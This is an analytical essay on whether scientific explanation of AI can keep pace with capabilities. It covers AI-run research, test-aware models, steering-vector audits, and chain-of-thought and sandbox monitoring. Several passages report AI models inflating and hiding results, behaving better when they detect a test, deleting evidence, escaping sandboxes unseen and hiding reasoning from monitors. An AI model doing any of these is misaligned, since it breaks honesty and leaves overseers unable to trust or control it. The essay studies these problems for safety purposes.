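To make the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had used it to rate more than sixty research tasks.

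The rise since February is striking, though a Claude model may not assess Claude's contribution reliably. But the estimate measures who led the work, not how much anyone learned from it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that, by Anthropic's count, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. For research that AI carried out itself, the figure was 12%. Both figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Safety work also needs less computing power, so its share of the effort is probably larger than 6%. But only part of safety research tries to explain models,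 and these figures are no evidence that Anthropic directs most of its AI labour to explanation.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Each model had to find a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by people that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

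On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI corrected for the slowdown and excluded improvements that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's score typically varies by about one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

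Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. They did better but still did not match it. Astra partly rebuilt the method without mentioning where it came from. Models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

This was a capability task with a clear score, which should have been the easier kind to automate. However, it tested only one invention. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so the model's failure may understate what the company's own researchers can get from its models.

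### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The task had no automatic score, and researchers who had written the original papers were asked to grade the results. Both questions were about understanding or monitoring models. One concerned the characters that language models adopt and how well people can control those characters. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

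Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired their own computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and request a clearer rewrite. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial data. The agent studying characters had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside its model, found no advantage in them, and concluded that no such signal gave one. Viet Nguyen, who graded that agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

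AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about concluding that AI is better at judging research than at doing it, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

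Unlike Epoch AI's models, these agents did not hide unfavourable results. One even made a useful finding about emergent misalignment: training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below the target on a set of 25 research tasks that required them to design their own experiments and measures.

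Models' judgement may be improving, though. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A Claude model that could see how things turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is still a reason not to treat the failures of mid-2026 as permanent.

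AI is best at the engineering that capability research and explanatory research both need, and worst at deciding what would count as a good answer. Explanatory research depends more on that decision, so for now AI probably helps capability research more.

### Why mathematics went faster

AI has made much more progress on some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line.

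The code has 17 million lines, but others confirmed it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
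4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Lean would reject bad ideas, so Claude could try any number of them, and nobody had to trust it or know how it found the argument. Jarred Sumner, who set it to work, is not a mathematician and just asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. But METR (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, warns that such stories can hide expertise in choosing problems, training models and checking solutions. In this case, experts had already written down precisely what it would mean to prove the hypothesis, but there is no equivalent for the claim that a model is safe.

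### Which questions about AI can be checked?

Some questions about a model do have answers that people can check without trusting whoever supplied them.

| Question | How to check an answer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a request that makes the model reveal a password? | Send the proposed request | If nobody finds one, it may still exist |
| Does this part of the network produce this answer? | Predict what will change without the part, then remove it | Other parts may compensate |
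| How often does the model fail at this kind of task? | Test it on a random sample | Other tasks, and whether the model behaves differently in tests |
| Can this method find hidden goals? | Hide goals in several models and count how many it finds | Whether real hidden goals resemble planted ones |
| Will the model ever betray its users? | No test is enough | Almost everything |

One example is enough to prove that a model can do something harmful, but testers can't prove that it never will, however many good answers they collect. If a model passes all of n independent random tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million times, they would need about three million tests without a failure, and the results would cover only situations like the ones they sampled.

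AI could therefore help most, at least at first, by searching for examples and proposing experiments. A developer that used AI this way to find many more faults before release would be safer, even if the developer could not prove that none remained.

### A model that investigates other models

Transluce, the laboratory that traced the error about 9.11 and 9.9, wants to train an AI system for this work. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), published in July, describes the plan. A user would ask the system a question about another model in ordinary language. The system would turn the question into a short program that tests the model, then find cases where the test is positive. The user could run the program to check the answer.

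Steinhardt gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The program for this question works as follows:

1. It takes a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult programming problems.
2. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The model under investigation does each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety test and once without.
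4. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program reports whether the average rating without the label is more than 1.5 points higher than with it.

To find sandbagging, the system has to suggest task descriptions for which the answer is yes.

Steinhardt wants to train it on the results of a large and varied collection of such programs, generated with help from existing research papers. During training it would be given some of a program's outputs and predict the rest, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. The correct outputs come from running the program, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. Transluce would then reward the system for solving harder problems with checkable answers, and finally teach it to answer questions in ordinary language. Transluce plans to scale up in stages so that it can check at each one whether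 the approach is working.

The text from a natural language autoencoder may be invented, but an answer from Transluce's system would come with an experiment that anyone could repeat. The system might be as hard to explain as the model it investigates, but this would matter less because people could check its answers, just as it did not matter how Claude found its proof.

Users would still have to guard against chance results. Suppose the difference between the two ratings is random and typically varies by three points from task to task. An average over 20 tasks will then exceed 1.5 points about 1.3% of the time. If the system tries 1,000 descriptions, about 13 will look like sandbagging by chance. Running the program again on 20 new tasks for each of those 13 would eliminate nearly all of them.

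A harder problem is whether the program tests what the user meant to ask. For example, a model might ignore an obvious label but recognise a test from subtler clues, or the rating model might miss what is wrong with a reply. Experts had years to examine the one precise statement that the Riemann hypothesis needed, but each new question about a model would need a new program, and somebody would have to decide whether it is the right one. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that programs of this kind can express every well-defined question about overseeing a model. Even if he is right, many of the most important questions, such as whether a model is trustworthy, are not yet well defined.

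### Explanations that only an AI can follow

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Alpöge and Claude also have an unpublished version of the proof in words, which is more than 250,000 pages long. At 50 pages a day, it would take almost 14 years to read. Leading mathematicians Terence Tao and James Maynard expect people to need time to absorb the ideas. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that the proof still lacks a complete human explanation.

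An explanation of an advanced AI model could turn out the same way. It might predict the model's behaviour very well but be so long and intricate that only another AI could follow it.

There is a good case that this would count as scientific understanding. No single physicist understands every part of a large particle detector. Each relies on colleagues who know the magnets or the software, and an AI could be one more specialist. On this view, an explanation is good if a person or an AI can use it to answer questions about cases that nobody has tried. The engineer's account of the barred sevens meets this standard, unlike the clerk's error rate. Deutsch, who counts any entity that creates explanations as a person, has no reason to exclude an AI from science.

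But human specialists can train students and explain the main idea to people in other fields. Their colleagues can then notice a bad assumption or use the idea on a different problem. If only an AI can follow an explanation, people get its conclusions but lose most of these benefits. The mathematicians who want to understand the Riemann proof already know it is correct, so they must want more than a correct result.

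The second argument is stronger if scientific understanding means understanding by people. The AI might understand the model, while people would only know that the AI's predictions had been right so far. That could still be enough for the explanation view, which needs science to predict and control advanced AI, as long as people can safely rely on what the AI tells them.

People can sometimes test an AI auditor without reading its explanations. Suppose an auditor gives a bank a ten-million-line explanation of its cheque reader, along with 500 unusual cheques it predicts the reader will misread. The bank's manager scans the cheques, and the reader misreads 490 of them. She now has strong evidence that the auditor can predict errors on cheques like these, even though she hasn't read any of the explanation.

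She has much less evidence about questions she can't test, such as whether the reader contains a hidden trigger that a criminal could use. A good record on testable questions supports the auditor's other answers only if the auditor is equally careful with both, and assuming so is another guess about how a model generalises. If its training rewarded only answers that people could check, it may have learned to be accurate only when someone can check. Epoch AI's test gives some reason for concern, since both models' write-ups made their results seem better than they were. The bank could use a second AI to examine the first, but if both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes.

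People can therefore safely rely on an explanation they can't follow if they can easily test its predictions and a wrong answer would do little harm before they caught it. But a powerful AI system might behave differently once it had real power, and nobody can safely test the most important prediction, which is how it would behave then.

AI could also try to shorten the explanation. Simon and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read. Researchers could test whether an AI has produced one by giving its explanation to one group of people but not another, then asking both groups to predict what the model will do in new cases. If the first group did much better, the explanation would have given them some understanding of their own. But such tests need human readers, so they would not speed up along with the rest of the research.

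## Does control depend on explanation?

People can have some control over a system without knowing how it works. A bank manager has some control over a cheque reader if a clerk must approve every reading, and engineers and doctors have managed much more dangerous things in the same way. Yet both sides of the debate about AI assume that control depends on explanation. Those who expect science to explain AI usually hope that the explanation will let them control it, while those who expect capabilities to run ahead fear that they will lose control without one.

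### Machines and medicines that came before their theory

As LeCun told Rahimi, the steam engine came before the theory that explains it. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built one to pump water out of a mine. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of such engines more than a century later, in 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics date from around 1850.

High-pressure steam boilers often burst on American steamboats, killing many people, and engineers disagreed about the cause. Some thought that overheated boilers produced explosive hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments for the US government, burst some boilers on purpose and ruled out the hydrogen theory. In 1852 Congress ordered yearly inspections of passenger steamboats. Inspectors filled each boiler with cold water and pumped it to one and a half times the working pressure. Cold water hardly compresses,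 so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test instead of exploding. Deaths from explosions fell sharply over the next few years, although a patched boiler on the *Sultana* blew up in 1865 and more than 1,100 people died. The inspectors needed to know how much pressure the metal could stand, which they could not have learned from thermodynamics.

The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a usable theory of lift for real wings. Ludwig Prandtl published the first one in 1918. The brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides low over sand, where a crash usually broke the glider without hurting the pilot.

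William Morton, a dentist, demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846, and scientists still have no complete account of how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd studied deaths at ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952 and attributed about one death per 1,560 operations to anaesthesia. Such deaths have since become at least ten times rarer, partly because anaesthetists now continuously measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. If it drops, they can help the patient breathe or reduce the dose without knowing exactly how the drug causes unconsciousness.

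### Reactors, where theory came first

Physicists explained nuclear fission in early 1939, before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942. Learning to run a reactor by trial and error alone would have been dangerous.

In a nuclear reactor, each fission causes an average of k further fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, stays steady at exactly 1 and grows above 1. If k were 1.001 and each generation of fissions took a thousandth of a second, the power would grow by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7, every second, which is too fast for an operator to control. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come out seconds late, which stretches the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second. The power then grows by only about 1% a second, and the operator has time to push in the control rods. Once k passes about 1.0065, however, the neutrons released immediately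 can sustain the reaction without the late ones, and the extra time disappears. Physicists could calculate that limit, but without the theory someone might have discovered it by crossing it.

Theory did not cover everything. In 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, lost power within hours of startup because fission was producing a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The physicists quickly found the cause, but they could restart the reactor only because cautious engineers had built about 500 more fuel channels than the design called for.

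### Explanation without a cure

An explanation can also be excellent but give hardly any control. In 1949 Linus Pauling and colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In 1956 Vernon Ingram found the exact fault, a single wrong building block in the protein. Yet US regulators did not approve the first drug that reduces attacks of the disease until 1998, or the first treatments that alter patients' genes until 2023.

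AI developers can usually change a model's weights, which puts them in a better position than those doctors. But if they publish the weights, they could explain a dangerous fault perfectly and still be unable to repair the copies other people have downloaded.

### What made trial and error work

Engineers and doctors managed without theory because they could repeat their trials, enough people survived most failures to learn from them, and the things they tested behaved the same way outside the test. A boiler, for example, is equally strong whether or not an inspector is present.

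Repeated trials are easier with AI than they were with boilers. A developer can run the same model a million times, change one word of the input and run it again. But each new model is partly different from the last, so some of what developers learned from earlier models no longer applies.

Failures so far have been survivable, including the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real companies and people. But millions of people may use identical copies of a model with the same fault, whereas a faulty boiler endangered only the people near it. And if a very capable system escaped human control, there might be no chance to try again, so for that risk AI looks more like the reactor than the glider.

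Testing has changed the result before, even with a machine that could not recognise a test. De Havilland tested part of the fuselage of its Comet, the first jet airliner, by raising and lowering the pressure to imitate flights. The section lasted more than 15,000 cycles, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights. Investigators found that engineers had earlier put the test section under very high pressure to prove its strength, which had made the metal around the weak points more resistant to cracks. The problem is worse with AI, because a model can often tell that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

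### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic met this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's account of the model's tests, describes 100 invented situations meant to draw out harmful behavior. In one, a model that had broken company rules could delete the evidence during a maintenance period, when nobody would log the deletion. The older Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in about 11% of the situations. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

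Throwing out the answers in which the model mentioned its suspicions and counting the rest would have worked only if it always mentioned them, so researchers compared the activity inside an early version of the model with that inside the final one. On these tests, a feature for fake or suspicious content was among those that had grown most during training. The model seemed to be increasingly treating the situations as artificial.

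They then tried to suppress that recognition with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity, or subtract from it, to push its behaviour in some direction. One of Anthropic's came from two short prompts, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". With invented numbers, and three of them instead of thousands, the method works like this:

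| | Activity |
|---|---|
| After the "fictional" prompt | (0.9, 0.4, 0.7) |
| After the "real" prompt | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7) |
| Difference, which is the steering vector | (0.8, −0.1, 0) |
| Model reading a test | (1.0, 0.2, 0.5) |
| The same activity minus the vector | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |

The prompts share nearly everything, including grammar and length, so most of that cancels out in the difference, leaving a vector that mainly represents "fictional". Subtracting this vector at every word should make the model treat the test as more real. Researchers multiply the vector by a strength chosen by trial and error, because too low a strength has no effect and too high a strength makes the model write nonsense.

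Anthropic tried fourteen vectors, four from pairs of prompts and ten from a sparse autoencoder. All of them made the model mention tests less often, and some brought back harmful behaviour.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Harmful actions | Harmful actions with a vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
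| Chances to commit financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The unaltered model refused to delete the incriminating files and never mentioned a test. With a vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them. The original model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. Subtracting ten random autoencoder features at the same strength as the other autoencoder features produced no harmful actions, so the effect did not come from simply disturbing the model.

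### Why both sides can claim it

Nanda jokes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic succeeded with "incredibly stupid methods". Anthropic didn't need to trace the circuit by which the model recognised a test, and the sparse autoencoder did no better than a pair of prompts. If control needs only methods this simple, it can keep up with capabilities much more easily than explanation can.

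The case is just as useful to people who want to study models' internals. Anthropic could tell from the model's outputs that something was wrong, because the model kept writing that it was in a test. But the outputs gave Anthropic no way to estimate what the model would have done if it hadn't believed this, and if the model hadn't written it down, Anthropic would not have had even that warning.

Some retellings exaggerate the result. Google DeepMind concluded that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment, and put the true rate of misbehaviour at roughly 8%. That figure came from the most effective of the fourteen vectors, and most gave 5% or less. Even 8% is below Sonnet 4's 11%, though with only 100 situations the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic's own conclusion, that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's improvement, fits the numbers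 better.

The 8% figure is also hard to interpret. When the altered model deleted the files, it didn't reason about whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without being altered. The vector may have damaged the model's judgement, or removed some of its ethics along with its suspicion. This crude tool was enough to show that the original score of zero was unreliable, but researchers would need to know more precisely what it changed to find the right score.

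### Models that react to tests in different ways

Within weeks Anthropic had the same trouble with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It did not publish the full results of tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said Haiku had recognised the tests so often that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

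A quick experiment in November suggests that newer models react more strongly to signs of being tested (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line lowered the cheating rate from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had at first looked honest, with almost no cheating in most of the other environments, but it cheated on a standard programming task with a flaw it could exploit. The results are tentative, but they are consistent with a model that has learned to behave well mainly when it expects somebody to check.

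Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, where an agent on a long task comes across a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. The models that did much worse in tests were mostly those that often guessed the purpose wrongly.

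So developers cannot correct their test scores by assuming that models always behave better in tests. The scores can be too high or too low, by an amount that depends on what the model infers the testers want. Hsu and Arnesen's method measures this error without requiring an explanation of the model. But it relies on the model already being in use, so it comes too late for a developer deciding whether to release it.

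### Reasoning that models no longer write down

If testers can't trust what a model does, they can read what it writes while it decides. Models that reason before they answer do part of their work in a written chain of thought, and people can see that part as long as the model still needs to write it down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called reading it a promising but fragile opportunity. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and answers alone. Another AI model can do the reading, and nobody has to understand the network.

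OpenAI was still optimistic in March 2026. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models as bad at shaping their written reasoning when instructed to, and presented this as reassuring because a model that cannot do this will find it hard to hide a plan.

By November OpenAI had changed its forecast. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Some architectural changes and lower loss after pre-training improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over what models write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity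 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the link between lower loss and better unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, the rapid fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 made its models' thinking harder to read as they got better at predicting text.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic support this. The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. On 2 December the UK AI Security Institute published its own tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

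凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on those tests, reports that, without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

The institute also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures somewhat overstate the model's success, because the institute tested a version without its usual safeguards and left out the runs in which the model refused, which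 were 64% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Monitors are therefore still worth having, and OpenAI now runs one whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools. But reading a model's reasoning, which was the easiest substitute for understanding its internal workings, is becoming a worse one. Lindsey concludes that researchers urgently need monitors that read the model's internal activity directly.

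### Studying AI from the top down

Monitors of that kind need not explain the whole network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 AI Frontiers article that people can make AI much safer without a mechanistic explanation. They write that an AI model is a complex system, with huge numbers of parts and weak connections between them, and that such systems have properties that appear only at a large scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore think researchers should begin with a model's large-scale patterns and work downwards only where that helps.

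Hendrycks and Hiscott have some good evidence. Models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla that performed one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to find patterns across many neurons that represent a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. The Sonnet 4.5 audit successfully used steering vectors, which are tools of this type.

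The comparison with weather fails for systems that can deceive. A storm does not change course because a meteorologist is watching, so its past behaviour is a fair guide to its future. A deceptive model could produce whatever large-scale behaviour its testers hoped to see, and more observation would only make them more confident. On this argument, people have to inspect such a system's internal workings.

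People have caught a deceptive machine by testing it from the outside. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and then made the engine run cleaner. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that one car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They could do this without reading the software, and the cars did only a little harm while they took the measurements. If an AI model behaved well until it had a chance to do something irreversible, investigators could not observe its misbehaviour in real conditions before the serious harm was done.

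Hendrycks and Hiscott can accept much of the argument about deception, since their own methods already look inside the model. The remaining disagreement is over how much detail an inspector needs. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone, and suspected that recognising a test merely reminded the model of its principles. A model that deceived on purpose might be harder to expose by subtracting its internal activity on one prompt from its activity on another, especially if developers had trained it until the warning signals disappeared.

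Researchers could test whether control depends on explanation by building models that misbehave only when they detect no signs of testing, then having inspectors try to catch them with simple tools. If the tools keep working as these models become more capable, people can control this danger with very little explanation. Otherwise, inspectors will need the detailed account of how a model works that Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer prioritize.

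## How to act while the gap remains

Nobody knows yet how much detail an inspector needs to catch a deceptive model, but developers have to decide now which models to train and release. The explanation view and the outrunning view lead to different recommendations, although they overlap on several points.

### What each view recommends

Someone who expects science to explain AI in time should put money and good researchers into that science, keep capable models available for study, and base release decisions on what the researchers find. Amodei (2026) is fairly close to this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

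Someone who expects capabilities to outrun understanding should want to slow the capabilities down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Someone who thinks advanced AI can't be explained should either oppose building it or rely on controls that work without an explanation, such as requiring a clerk to approve every cheque.

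Not everyone fits into one camp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that AI which builds better AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He wanted companies to slow down but not stop.

Some actions make sense whichever view is right. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about pausing, but in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) he supports three of Amodei's proposals for new laws. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Bank regulators already do something similar by placing supervisors inside some banks. The evaluators can check that companies use explanations of their models if researchers find them soon, and may at least notice trouble early if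 researchers don't.

Companies also have good reason under both views to protect their models' weights from theft, because a thief could ignore the developer's precautions. Governments have good reason to prepare for a slowdown even if they never order one. In July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They argued in their letter that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Little would be lost by preparing that option if understanding arrived early, and people might badly need it if understanding came late.

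### How hard is the problem?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, drew a chart of how hard it might be to align advanced AI. The scale runs from trivial to impossible. The steps in between are, in order of increasing difficulty, the steam engine, the Apollo Moon programme and P versus NP, a question in theoretical computer science that has resisted proof for decades. The levels call for very different plans, roughly as follows.

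| Difficulty | What success would take | A suitable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Ordinary training | Release models and fix small faults |
| Steam engine | Trial and error | Test, release gradually, repair what fails |
| Apollo | A huge effort that solves most problems before launch | Slow down and pay for the research first |
| P versus NP | A fundamental discovery that might take decades | Wait for the discovery |
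| Impossible | Nothing would work | Don't build the system |

Suppose a developer thinks the problem has a 50% chance of being no harder than the steam engine, a 40% chance of being about as hard as Apollo, and a 10% chance of being harder still. The steam engine might be its best single guess, but a plan that works only if the problem is no harder than that has a 50% chance of being inadequate. A better plan would use trial and error while it works, fund the research an Apollo-sized problem would need, and keep the ability to stop.

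Recent success in aligning models doesn't settle how hard alignment will be. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought that most current models were fairly well aligned and still gave the Apollo level of difficulty a substantial probability. Developers had so far met only problems they could easily see, in which badly behaved models wrote their reasoning down, acted openly and responded to invented scenarios. If models at this stage would look much the same whether the whole problem was easy or hard, their good behaviour is little evidence either way. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, likewise told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

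Hubinger worried most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. A model that did well at such tasks might learn to seek money and influence, and then hide this from its developers so that they wouldn't train it away. In early 2024, he gave this a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic. Nearly two years later, he thought developers had done too little training of this kind to find out. His argument has become stronger since, because the newest models write down less of their reasoning.

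Even the easier levels may not be safe. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people would probably still fail at that level unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. This seems too pessimistic about faults that do limited damage, but it is a fair warning about trial and error in general, since engineers learned much of what they knew about boilers from explosions that killed steamboat passengers.

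### A release decision with invented numbers

Partial understanding can still be valuable, and a simple decision shows how much. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system. In invented units, release yields 10 if the system is safe and −100 if it is not. Holding the system back yields 5 either way, because the company can go on selling an older one. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the average value of release is

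10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is greater than 5 only if p is below 5/110, or about 4.5%. The company initially estimates the risk at 10%, which makes release worth −1 on average, so the company should hold the system back.

Now the company gets a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would be unsafe and 900 safe. The table also shows what happens if some unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 50% of unsafe systems.

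| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that pass | 20 | 50 |
| Safe systems that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Risk after a pass | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Average value of release after a pass | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Better decision after a pass | Release | Hold back |

The company sees the same pass in both cases. What it should do depends on how good the test is, which it can't tell from the pass itself.

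With no test, the company holds back and gets 5. With a test that catches 80%, it releases the systems that pass, holds back the rest and gets 6.95 on average. If it believes the test catches 80% but the true figure is 50%, it gets only 3.8, which is less than it would get with no test.

If a researcher showed that the system recognised the test, the company would therefore go back to holding and get 5 instead of 3.8, a gain of 1.2. Anthropic learned something of this kind when it subtracted steering vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without explaining the model in depth. But partial understanding is valuable only if it changes a decision. Improving the test from 50% to 60% would not change the decision here, because a pass justifies release only if the test catches a little over 61%.

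The example is simplified, and its answer depends heavily on the starting risk, which nobody knows for a real system. If that risk were 5%, a company would be right to release after a pass even with the weaker test. The size of the loss matters even more. If releasing an unsafe system caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, release would be right only below a risk of 0.05%, and the test would have to catch about 99.6% of unsafe systems, which no present alignment test comes close to doing.

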